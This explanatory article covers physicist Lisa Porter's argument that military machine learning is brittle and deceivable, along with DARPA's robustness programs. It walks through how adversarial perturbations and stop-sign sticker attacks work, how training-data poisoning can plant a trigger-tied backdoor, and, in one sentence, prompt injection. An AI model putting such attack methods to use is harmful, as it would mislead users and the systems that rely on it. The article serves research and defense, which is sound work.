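# Lisa Porter on the fragility of machine learning in defense AI

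## Lisa Porter's career and her role in Pentagon research

Lisa Porter, an American physicist, was the second-ranking research official in the US Department of Defense from 2018 to 2020. She argued that machine learning was useful for narrow tasks but brittle, opaque and easy to deceive, and that the military should not yet rely on it where failure would have serious consequences. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she made this argument at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference on intelligence drawn from maps and imagery. She also praised the promise of artificial intelligence there, but did not expect it to be ready for critical defense uses for some time.

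Porter's public record on AI is small, consisting mostly of one congressional hearing, one reported keynote, one long interview and one reported panel. Her earlier jobs explain much of her position, especially the four years she spent running a research agency for the intelligence services.

Machine learning is software that learns a task from examples rather than from written rules. The simplest case is a classifier, a program that takes an input, such as a satellite photograph, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "bus". To build one, engineers gather training data, in this case thousands of photographs that people have already labeled. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each label. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the parameters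 slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Engineers then test the program on photographs not used in training.

Nobody writes down what a truck looks like. Whatever the program has learned about trucks is spread across its parameters, and the test score measures how it performs on photographs similar to the ones engineers collected. A basic classifier can only choose from its list of labels, so it labels a photograph of a tractor as a truck or a bus.

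### From solar physics to research management

Porter earned a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1989 and a doctorate in applied physics at Stanford in 1994, with a thesis on how waves heat the solar corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced her best-known appointment in a 2008 release, *DNI Names First Director of IARPA*. The release credits her with more than 25 publications, in fields that include plasma physics, explosives detection and vibration control in flexible structures, but it does not list machine learning. Judging by that record, she came to the subject as a physicist who had managed research in many areas, and her criticism is best read as that of an informed buyer and tester of such systems more than of someone who built them.

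Porter worked at MIT from 1994, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, and at the contractor Logos Technologies, according to Riverside Research, a research organization whose board she joined in 2020. She then moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Her projects there included quiet helicopter rotors, according to Nextgov's *NASA aeronautics official moves to new intell agency* (2008). She also worked on design tools that used simulations of fluid flow to predict performance from physics, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008). Engineers can usually say under what conditions the equations behind such tools stop holding, but they have no comparable account of when a classifier trained on examples will stop working.

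In May 2005 she moved to NASA to run its aeronautics research. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, wrote in an internal memo that within 60 days she had drawn up a restructuring plan that turned the aeronautics directorate toward fundamental research. She later worked under Griffin again at the Pentagon.

### IARPA

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, or IARPA, is the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA. Steve Nixon, the intelligence official who first led it in an acting capacity, made the case for it in AFCEA's *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, published in October 2007. He said new intelligence technology was taking longer and costing more, and agencies often cancelled projects halfway. Long-term research also lost out whenever it competed with the daily demands of the campaign against terrorism, which every agency faced. "You're always shooting at the closest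 wolf to the sled," he said. He proposed merging research units from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency into one body separate from all three. It would have no laboratory of its own and pay universities, companies and national laboratories to do the work.

In January 2007, the intelligence office gave formal notice of its plan to create IARPA. Five months later, the House intelligence committee passed a bill that blocked it. According to Defense One, the committee objected that the new body would take research money from the agencies, and that nobody had explained in enough detail how it would operate, choose a director or get its discoveries to users. The committee added that other programs run by intelligence agencies were late, over budget and short of their performance targets. The intelligence office reduced IARPA's scope and funding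 and won approval in October. Porter, picked from more than 40 candidates, arrived early in 2008 to lead a staff of about 80 with a classified budget.

Porter had to defend research that would often fail while also maintaining that the money was under control. In *Q&A With*, an IEEE Spectrum interview from May 2008, Adee asked whether DARPA was already doing this work. Porter answered that DARPA served the defense mission and that any intelligence use of its results was often incidental. She said IARPA would take on "the really hard problems" with good ideas that might not succeed, and that failure was acceptable. She was recruiting at the time, and she told candidates that anyone who could convince her of an idea could try it and would be allowed to fail.

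Porter attached conditions to "high-risk, high-payoff" research. In *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA)* (2008), a briefing that November, she said failure was acceptable only if it did not come from a lapse in technical or managerial integrity and if the researchers fully documented their results. A program that failed under those terms still left a reliable record of what did not work. By June 2011 she had added a warning, telling prospective contractors in capital letters in *Overview to NDIA Small Business Conference* (2011) that high risk "is not a free pass for stupidity".

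Both briefings contain the test that a proposal had to pass. Porter called it the Heilmeier questions. DARPA's own name for it is the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who directed that agency in the 1970s. Porter's version, slightly condensed, runs:

1. What are you trying to do?
2. How do people do it now, who does it, and what are the limits of present approaches?
3. What is new about your approach, and why could it succeed at this time?
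4. If you succeed, what difference will it make?
5. How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the mid-term and final exams?

Under the second question, she asked whether applicants knew the state of the art and had considered all the options. Under the third, she wanted a first-order analysis, a rough calculation of whether the approach could work. The fifth question constrains a running program the most. For example, applicants proposing video search software must say before receiving money how they will measure progress and what halfway result would count as a pass. Without such a figure, people can mistake a good demonstration for a result. IARPA had some experience with this kind of scoring before Porter arrived, having helped fund an open, metrics-based evaluation of tools that search video by its content in October 2007.

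IARPA started a program only when it had both a good idea and a good person to lead it. Each program had an end date and a measurable goal, typically three to five years out, with milestones along the way. A successor could build on the results, but it had to compete for funding against every other new proposal. Program managers also served limited terms. Porter explained on her slides that the agency should not "institutionalize" programs and that somebody should always be questioning the status quo. IARPA explored ideas too raw for a full program through "seedlings", contracts of nine to twelve months meant to determine whether a program was warranted.

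Three offices did the work. Smart Collection worked on how to decide what information to gather, which Porter explained to Adee with the old joke about the drunk who looks for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is there. Incisive Analysis was for analysts who had far more material than they could read. Safe and Secure Operations covered cybersecurity and quantum information. The 2011 slides expand the 2008 descriptions of the first two offices to include methods for checking the truth of data from varied sources, and for estimating and communicating uncertainty and risk. Neither addition mentions machine learning, but both bear on Porter's later views because an analyst relying on a classifier needs them.

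How strictly IARPA applied its rules under Porter is hard to establish because the best figures come from after her tenure. In *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, a peer-reviewed study from 2018, Bonvillian found that Porter had consciously tried to reproduce DARPA's strengths. He relied largely on Jason Matheny, a later director, for the details. Under Matheny, IARPA often paid several teams to pursue the same goal and scored them on the same metrics. Senior staff, outside technical experts and the agencies due to receive the technology reviewed each program every six months, and IARPA typically dropped at least one team per phase. About a quarter of the budget went to independent testing and evaluation, a remarkable share for a research agency. That share fits the principles in Porter's slides, but it is not evidence of what she herself spent.

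Porter left IARPA in May 2012. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named her successor that August and promised in ODNI's *DNI Clapper Names New IARPA Director* (2012) that the new director would keep up the "high bar for technical excellence" she had set.

She went into industry as a senior vice president of Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, a research subsidiary of the manufacturer Teledyne Technologies, and became its president. She then joined In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies on behalf of the CIA and other agencies, as executive vice president and head of its laboratories. In-Q-Tel's work, which she had described in 2008 as high-risk but near-term, brought her closer to products that agencies might soon use.

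### The Pentagon's research office and the JAIC

On February 1, 2018, the Pentagon split its large acquisition office in two, as Congress had ordered in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. One office kept responsibility for buying and maintaining equipment. The other, under a new under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of technology strategy, and Griffin became its head that month. SpacePolicyOnline's *Mike Griffin Departing DOD* lists DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the military) and the department's laboratories as parts of the research and engineering office.

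Porter was nominated for the new post of deputy to the under secretary. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. David Honey*, written for a later nominee, describes the deputy as the most senior official below the under secretary, with the power to act on the under secretary's behalf. Porter's biography, *Dr. Lisa Porter*, on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the job as sharing responsibility for research, development and prototyping across the department.

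At her confirmation hearing on May 10, 2018, Porter spoke mostly about the "valley of death", the gap between the laboratory and operational use where promising technologies stall. In *Statement of Lisa J. Porter* (2018), she told senators that the problem was neither new nor unique to government. She proposed building prototypes early, with the people who would use them, and learning from "meaningful failures" what an idea could do and where its limits lay. That required sound science to guide the tests and a "willingness to stop doing the things that do not work". The statement mentions machine learning once, in a list of advanced capabilities that other countries and groups were using against the United States. Porter had not yet argued publicly about its weaknesses, but she was already describing the standard by which she would later judge it, which had changed little since her time at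 IARPA.

The research office controlled only part of the Pentagon's work on AI. In June 2018 the department launched the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, to bring AI into use across the armed forces, and placed it under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the center had only recently begun operating when Deasy and Porter testified together before a House subcommittee on December 11, 2018. Porter made her fullest official statement on AI at that hearing, and Deasy discussed setting up the center (Deasy, 2018, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*).

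Porter oversaw DARPA's research into the weaknesses of machine learning, but not the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was charged with fielding the technology. Her doubts could therefore influence what the department studied more directly than what it deployed. She later criticized both the JAIC and the limited authority of her own office.

### Resignation and LogiQ

Griffin and Porter told their staff on June 23, 2020, that they had resigned, effective July 10. In a joint email, they gave one reason, "a private-sector opportunity" that they had decided to pursue together. The email's text appears in Sherman's *Griffin to step down* (2020), a report for the trade publication Inside Defense. Defense One's *The Pentagon's Research Chief and His Deputy Are Resigning* (2020) reviewed the same email and reported the same reason. The two thanked their staff for their "devotion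 to technical excellence and technical truth", a pairing that had appeared at the end of Porter's IARPA slides since 2008.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper issued a statement crediting Porter and Griffin with having "advanced critical work on the department's modernization priorities". Inside Defense dated it June 23 and SpaceNews June 24. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, said they were leaving to set up their own company, according to The Jerusalem Post. The company was LogiQ, a management, scientific and technical consultancy that Porter co-founded and that she and Griffin ran as co-presidents.

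## Why she called machine learning brittle and easy to deceive

The hearing of December 11, 2018, lasted one hour and ended when House members left to vote. Representative Elise Stefanik of New York chaired the House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. She asked whether the United States was already falling behind in AI, and Porter answered that it was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Few members of Congress attended, according to C4ISRNET, a military technology publication.

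Porter did not dismiss machine learning. She told the subcommittee that it had become "remarkably good" at classification and prediction when it had very large amounts of training data. It could help find objects in drone video and satellite images, she said, or detect threats on computer networks. But she also saw "hype and confusion" about the state of the art. Her criticisms are spread over her opening remarks, her answers to members, and the written statement that accompanied them, Porter (2018), *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications*. Together they make this list:

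- A system that does well on a commercial task may do badly on a military one, so the military needs measures of success tied to each mission.
- Training takes enormous amounts of data, and people must spend enormous labor preparing it.
- Systems perform poorly on data that differ from their training data.
- Systems cannot explain what they do, which makes them hard to trust.
- They need a lot of computing power.
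- People can deceive them, either by altering what they see or by tampering with the data they learn from.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

Training favors any pattern that reduces error on the training examples, even one that has little to do with the object. Suppose engineers want a program that tells trucks from tractors, and 95 percent of their truck photographs show pavement while 95 percent of their tractor photographs show a field. A program that used only the ground to decide would be right 95 percent of the time. It would score about the same on test photographs held back from the same collection, so the engineers would see nothing wrong. If an army then parked its trucks in a field, the program would label nearly all of them tractors.

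Real classifiers combine many patterns. Some belong to the object and others to the conditions of the photograph, and an ordinary test score does not separate the two. Researchers call a change from one kind of data to another "domain shift". Porter called the resulting loss of performance brittleness.

Her example was ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, led a two-year campaign in which more than 50,000 workers from 167 countries produced about 15 million labeled images. Porter wrote, without giving figures, that algorithms trained on them did impressively well on similar pictures but not on satellite imagery. This is easy to understand, because most people take photographs from near the ground, with the object large in the frame, while a satellite image shows a truck as a small rectangle with no visible wheels. Such brittleness is expensive because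 a military that wants the same performance on satellite images may have to pay for another labeling campaign.

Porter also called machine learning systems "narrow in what they can do", which is no longer true. A single general-purpose model can now answer questions, write software and interpret pictures, and such models have overtaken specialist systems even on overhead images. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 35,491 questions about drone photographs, such as what make a vehicle is, how large it is, and whether the same car appears in two views. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, scored 59.88 out of 100. GeoChat, a small model from 2024 whose training included aerial images, scored 8.31. Size and age explain part of that gap, but Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model not much larger than GeoChat, scored 36.08.

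Porter's claim that machine learning is brittle has held up better than her claim that it is narrow. On a set of eight tasks, Astra lost 15.81 points between the lowest and highest camera heights. It lost 11.76 points as the camera tilted from 30 degrees below the horizon to straight down, and the other eleven models that Zhou and colleagues compared in this way also did worse on the straight-down views. Some of this loss has nothing to do with training, because a higher camera records fewer pixels of each car and a vertical view hides its sides. A person would probably do worse too. But the models generally did best on the views most like ordinary photographs taken from the ground, as Porter's account would predict.

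Other tests of vision-language models, which take in images and text together, found similar weaknesses. *GeoScope* (2026) reports that most models fell increasingly short once an aerial view held more than about five objects of one kind, a number that any vehicle depot would exceed. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested 52 models on 10,738 satellite images of military scenes. The results were moderate, with clear weaknesses in marking objects' locations and in complex reasoning. General-purpose models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites. *OmniEarth* (2026) found that 19 models were still limited in fine detail, reasoning and robustness on a broader set of Earth-observation tasks.

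Low scores like these may only mean that the questions are hard. Testing one system on both familiar and unfamiliar data gives stronger evidence of brittleness. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested a detector, a program that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a 100-point scale that combines correct labels with accurate boxes, it scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers.

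The detector mainly had trouble telling one tracked vehicle with a turret from another once camouflage covered the details that distinguish them. Finding the vehicle was less of a problem, because most of the photographs were close-ups in which it remained plainly visible. Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Engineers can therefore reduce brittleness if they know in advance what change to expect. But the detector still scored well below its original level, and the experiment covered one detector and only 303 camouflaged images.

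How much accuracy drops on unfamiliar data varies widely between systems. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detection from drones and ground robots. Every detector lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the steadiest fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, and its score under a stricter rule for placing boxes barely changed. A detector's design appeared to matter more than its size.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to Porter's own example. They ran eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures on military footage from France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so it could not have been in the training data. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on a seemingly easy task, finding people and vehicles without having to name the type of vehicle.

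Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised that detector's score on views from the air from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on views from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is "still crucial". The evidence for this is weaker than it could have been, because the study included no detector trained on such images for comparison. Some low scores also came from a trivial error, in which a detector boxed a tank correctly except for its gun barrel.

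Defense laboratories still treat the problem as unsolved. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project that included the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list road layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the changes that degrade vehicle detectors. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for Dutch and Swedish defense research institutes in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They wrote that even large general-purpose models perform worse on unfamiliar data, especially in specialized fields. Military imagery is a difficult case because representative pictures are scarce and expensive to collect.

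### Small changes that alter the answer

Brittle systems can fail without anyone attacking them, but Porter was also concerned about deliberate deception, which she called spoofing or adversarial AI. A surprising form of this is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong.

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, shows how slight changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input x, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight w fixed in training, and adds up the results:

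score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Say that a score above zero means "truck" and a score below zero means "bus". An attacker who wants to lower the score can shift every input by a small amount e in whichever direction hurts. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the input, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it. Every shift then pushes the score down, and the total change is

−e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

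With 1,000 weights of size 1 and e = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A picture that scored +4 (a truck) now scores −6 (a bus), although no pixel has changed by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.3. The attack works because every change lowers the score, and with more inputs the score can fall further.

This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits easily. For a neural network, which has no single weight per pixel, they calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifted the pixel in the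 direction that increased it. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training a network of the same kind on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9 percent, though the network was still highly confident in its mistakes.

The arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers, but researchers dispute whether it explains the failures of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave in a nearly linear way around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks take. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), notes that researchers had still not agreed on a cause, which makes it hard to be sure of having fixed the fault.

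### The stop-sign experiment

Porter told the subcommittee that people could "spoof AI systems pretty easily" and that doing so had become almost a game. Her example was "a team at Berkeley" that put tape on stop signs, which an AI system then classified as 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. She was describing *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). Only two of the nine authors were at Berkeley, and the others were from the University of Michigan, the University of Washington, and Stony Brook University together with Samsung's research arm.

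Attacking a real sign is harder than attacking an image file, because the camera's distance and angle keep changing and very faint alterations are lost in printing and photography. The researchers therefore looked for one pattern that would fool a classifier across many photographs of the sign, and confined it to a few black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They tested the stickers on a classifier they had built, which recognized 17 kinds of American road sign with 91 percent accuracy.

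In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away, and the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving toward it at up to 20 miles an hour. The classifier mislabeled it in 84.8 percent of the video frames they sampled, but labeled a clean sign correctly in every frame. Against another classifier, based on German road signs, similar stickers worked in 80 percent of the stationary photographs and 87.5 percent of the video frames.

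| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers spelling out graffiti | American signs | 66.67% | not reported |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These percentages are the share of cases in which the classifier chose the specific wrong label the researchers wanted. In some cases, it only narrowly favored that label. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

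The conditions also favored the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifier's parameters, which an enemy would have to steal or approximate. They drove along a straight road and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures more loosely and at random, the share given the intended wrong label fell to 70 percent on the American classifier and 60 percent on the German one. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in at least 90 percent of cases.

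Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, thought the attack had worked because of the cropping. A car's camera captures the whole street, so a detector must first find the sign. Because detectors place their boxes imprecisely, the sticker pattern would reach the labeling stage shifted and rescaled. They ran two widely used detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported, however, that an improved version of their method fooled one of those two detectors.

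Porter's example showed that stickers on a real object can make a working classifier give an answer that an attacker has chosen. It did not show that anyone could do this to a car on the market or to a military system. Her conclusion was also broader than the experiment. She told members that if the military was to trust AI where the stakes were high, it had to do "much better" at preventing people from spoofing its systems. Her forecast at the GEOINT conference that critical defense uses would have to wait went even further.

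That conclusion is a judgment about risk, and it depends on things the stop-sign experiment did not measure: how often an enemy could learn enough about the system to fool it, how often the trick would work in the field, how much harm a mistake would do, and how often the same trick would fool a human observer. It also depends on how the system is used. A detector that an enemy can sometimes fool may still be worth using to choose which images an analyst looks at first, but be unacceptable for choosing targets.

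Even so, she had good grounds for caution. A test on ordinary pictures measures how often a system fails by accident, but not how often it will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. An enemy may not need specially computed stickers. In the tests by Stein and colleagues, camouflage that was not designed for the detector lowered its score by about 30 points. Language models have also made possible a form of deception that did not exist in 2018, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document or web page and the model follows it as an instruction.

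### Tampering with training data

Representative James Langevin of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Deasy how the Pentagon would protect the integrity of its data. After Deasy answered, Porter warned that once people recognize how important data are for training, "they are going to try to mess with your data", and the military could end up "training on the wrong thing".

Data poisoning happens earlier than the stop-sign attack, in which stickers fooled a classifier that had already learned its task properly. The attacker corrupts the training data, for example by labeling pictures of missile launchers as trucks, and the classifier learns the error. A careful attacker can also tie the error to a particular mark, so that the classifier mislabels only launchers that carry it. Such a classifier would pass an ordinary test, because none of the test pictures would contain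 the mark.

Two years after the hearing, a working group with members from the Army, the National Security Agency, West Point and the JAIC took up the same concern. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) wrote that much of the work on defenses dealt with altered inputs to a finished model and neglected data collection and training. Their example was software that learns the normal activity on a computer network and raises an alarm at anything unusual. If the network is already full of viruses during training, the software learns to treat them as normal. If the software keeps learning while in use, an intruder can make their traffic slightly stranger each day without ever setting off the alarm.

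They also cautioned against overstating the danger. Small changes in the training procedure could make published poisoning attacks fail, some labels were easier to attack than others, and nobody had properly measured how the laboratory results translated into real-world risk. They mainly recommended that organizations keep records of where their data and labels came from and who has handled them. For a collection like ImageNet, that would mean vouching for the work of more than 50,000 people. Porter herself advised the subcommittee to treat AI as one part of a larger system, because a classifier can't be more secure than the place where its training data are kept.

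## DARPA's AI Next campaign and the search for more robust AI

Porter told the subcommittee that DARPA was already working on several of the weaknesses she had listed, chiefly through AI Next, a campaign announced three months earlier, in September 2018. She put the cost at $2 billion over five years, or roughly $400 million a year. Representative Marc Veasey of Texas asked whether that was enough. She called it "a reasonable investment level" and said that how DARPA spent the money mattered too.

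The campaign's yearly funding was about 12 percent of DARPA's budget request, which was $3.4 billion according to slides that its deputy director, Highnam (2018), presented that October. But the campaign covered existing programs as well as new ones, so not all of the money was new, and not all of it went toward making machine learning less fragile. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* also lists faster hardware and the automation of office work, such as vetting people for security clearances, which Highnam hoped to cut to a week.

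### The three waves

DARPA justified the campaign with a history of AI in three waves:

- **First wave:** people write the rules. In tax software, for example, a rule might cancel a deduction once income passes a certain amount. The software fails on any case that nobody wrote a rule for.
- **Second wave:** this is machine learning. A classifier labels a picture "cat" because nearly all the training pictures with similar patterns of pixels carried that label.
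- **Third wave:** software would reason about what it sees in context. It would have some concept of a cat, and would recognize one by its pointy ears, four legs, tail and whiskers.

The cat examples come from Breaking Defense's report on the hearing, *Show Me The Data*. Only the first two waves of AI existed. Porter wrote that the department hoped for systems able "to reason as humans do, at least to some extent", such as one that could advise a soldier under time pressure and discount the soldier's biases. She called this the quintessential "DARPA-hard" problem and expected many false starts.

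DARPA's announcement of the AI Next campaign made much the same criticisms of second-wave machine learning systems as Porter did. The announcement, which I-Connect007 reprinted in *DARPA's $2 Billion Campaign to Develop Next Wave of AI Technologies*, added that these systems offered few guarantees of performance. Porter was therefore presenting her department's position as well as her own.

### Defenses against deception

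DARPA's main program on adversarial AI was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (DARPA, 2019) introduced it with the same stop-sign example Porter had used. Researchers had been building each defense against a particular attack, and attackers got around it by using another. GARD sought defenses that would work against many kinds of attack at once. Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said that machine learning had to be "incapable of being deceived", and compared the defenses to the immune system, which remembers an infection and responds better the next time. Research teams were to develop a theory of why learning systems can be fooled, build systems that resist deception, and create a shared place to test them.

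Most of what GARD released to the public helps researchers test defenses. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors, and training material from Google. Armory tests a defense against known attacks in a realistic scenario, which researchers can then change to see whether the result holds. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that DARPA (2021) acknowledged had begun outside the program. These tools address the problem that designers who choose the attacks for their own tests can easily make a weak defense look strong.

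In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against faint noise and physical stickers. DARPA had given some of them to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported his remarks but no figures on how well the defenses worked. A state-of-the-art defense is better than other defenses but could still fall short of what a mission needs, so Turek's claim was much smaller than Siegelmann's goal. The Pentagon requested a final $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024.

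DARPA started its next program in this area because little was known about attacks on AI outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. Over four rounds of exercises, the team would attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said the Pentagon had no well-developed way to test deployed battlefield AI for such weaknesses. The work was still at an early stage in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defense company BAE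 Systems.

More than six years after Porter's testimony, DARPA's *SABER* described the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". This supports her caution but leaves open how serious the danger is. DARPA added that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

### Learning from less data

Military organizations often can't reuse commercial training data. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, Tompkins (2022), then DARPA's director, told a Senate subcommittee that this is because military pictures and recordings come from unwilling subjects, damaged media or unusual sensors. DARPA's Learning with Less Labeling program aimed to train systems with a million times fewer labeled images, and then to adapt them to a new task with about 100 labeled examples.

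By April 2022, researchers had cut the amount of labeled data needed a thousandfold, with a 10 percent loss in accuracy. For a collection the size of ImageNet, that would leave 15,000 labels, which a small team could manage, and the goal of a millionfold cut would leave 15. Needing fewer labels makes it cheaper to retrain a brittle system after conditions change, but it does not prevent the drop in performance, and someone still has to notice the drop.

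Porter was proudest of AI Exploration, a program that quickly funded researchers to find out whether an idea could work. In the first round, DARPA made 16 awards of about $1 million each within 90 days of posting the topic. The awards funded research into whether building physics into machine learning would make it less brittle and let it work with less data.

Software that predicts the flight of an artillery shell shows how this can work. If it learns only from recorded flights, it may predict an impossible path for a firing angle missing from the records. Engineers can add a penalty during training for breaking the known equation of motion:

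total error = error on the recorded flights + λ × violation of the equation

The number λ sets how much weight the equation gets. The software needs fewer examples because the equation already rules out most wrong answers. The equation also holds at angles nobody recorded. The method appeals to a physicist, but it only works where a suitable equation exists, and there is none for what a truck looks like.

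By April 2022 DARPA had made 244 such awards on more than 37 topics, and at least two significant research investments had followed. Tompkins did not say whether either grew out of the physics work. Two is a small number, but the awards, much like IARPA's seedlings, were meant as cheap tests of risky ideas, and DARPA capped each at $1 million.

### Public research and the race with China

Representative Rick Larsen of Washington asked how the United States, where private companies drive innovation, could compete with China's state-directed approach. Porter answered that companies would fix flaws that drove customers away. If a recommendation system suggests movies that make no sense to people, they stop using it and the company loses revenue. The Pentagon could wait for such improvements and adopt them, using the Defense Innovation Unit to look for promising products. But companies would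 leave some problems alone "because they are hard or they are not relevant to their markets". For those, she said, the country needed DARPA, the national laboratories and universities, and had to accept that some of the work would fail.

Her reason about markets has held up better than her reason about difficulty. Companies tried to build systems that reason despite the difficulty, because customers would pay for them. But few customers outside the military will pay to find out whether an enemy can fool an armed drone, which is why SABER is the sort of work she had in mind. Even so, companies and government often need the same defenses. Turek said that DARPA had developed some of GARD's algorithms with researchers at Google.

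When Stefanik asked how anyone could measure the American lead over China, Porter pointed to academic talent in the United States, Britain and Canada. She attributed the American talent to decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which continued through the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. She said China understood the value of this system and was investing heavily in its own universities and startups. She also warned that China aimed to acquire American technology by legal and illicit means.

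Talent is a sensible measure of a country's prospects, but it is weak evidence of whose military systems work better. In response to China's large data-labeling workforce, Porter argued for algorithms that needed less data and that people could trust, rather than for a workforce of similar size. She saw research on the weaknesses of machine learning as part of how the United States would stay ahead.

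### Whether AI needed a third wave

The case for a third wave was that learning from examples alone would never be reliable enough. Tompkins was still making that case in 2022, at a conference panel where Porter also spoke. According to AFCEA's *Hypersonic Defense Poses Colossally Hard Problem*, she worried that many people were "trapped in this notion that the second wave is all we need" and did not understand its hidden biases or how easily people could still spoof it. She described the third wave as a fusion of the first two and urged skepticism about "AI pixie dust" until that wave matured. That June, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for a program to combine learning with explicit symbolic reasoning.

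Turek has used the example of a sticker that makes a classifier label a tank as a school bus. A system with a written rule that buses have no gun turret could reject the label, and engineers could read and check the rule. But the system must first recognize the turret, probably with a learned detector that an attacker can also fool. Adding rules helps only if fooling both the classifier and the detector is harder than fooling the classifier alone.

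Language models are the main evidence against the third-wave argument. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then have it attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers, and the model learns to work through intermediate steps without anyone writing rules of reasoning for it. DARPA's classification makes this second-wave AI, yet such models can take on a new task from a written instruction, use context and work on problems in many fields. DARPA was wrong to expect that turning computers "from tools into problem-solving partners" would require a different kind of AI.

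The fusion Tompkins described has arguably happened in part, because modern systems also run code and use databases, which are rule-based software. But a learned model still determines when to use those tools and how to interpret the results. DARPA also defined its goal loosely. In 2018 it described the third wave as "contextual adaptation", which a purely learned system could achieve.

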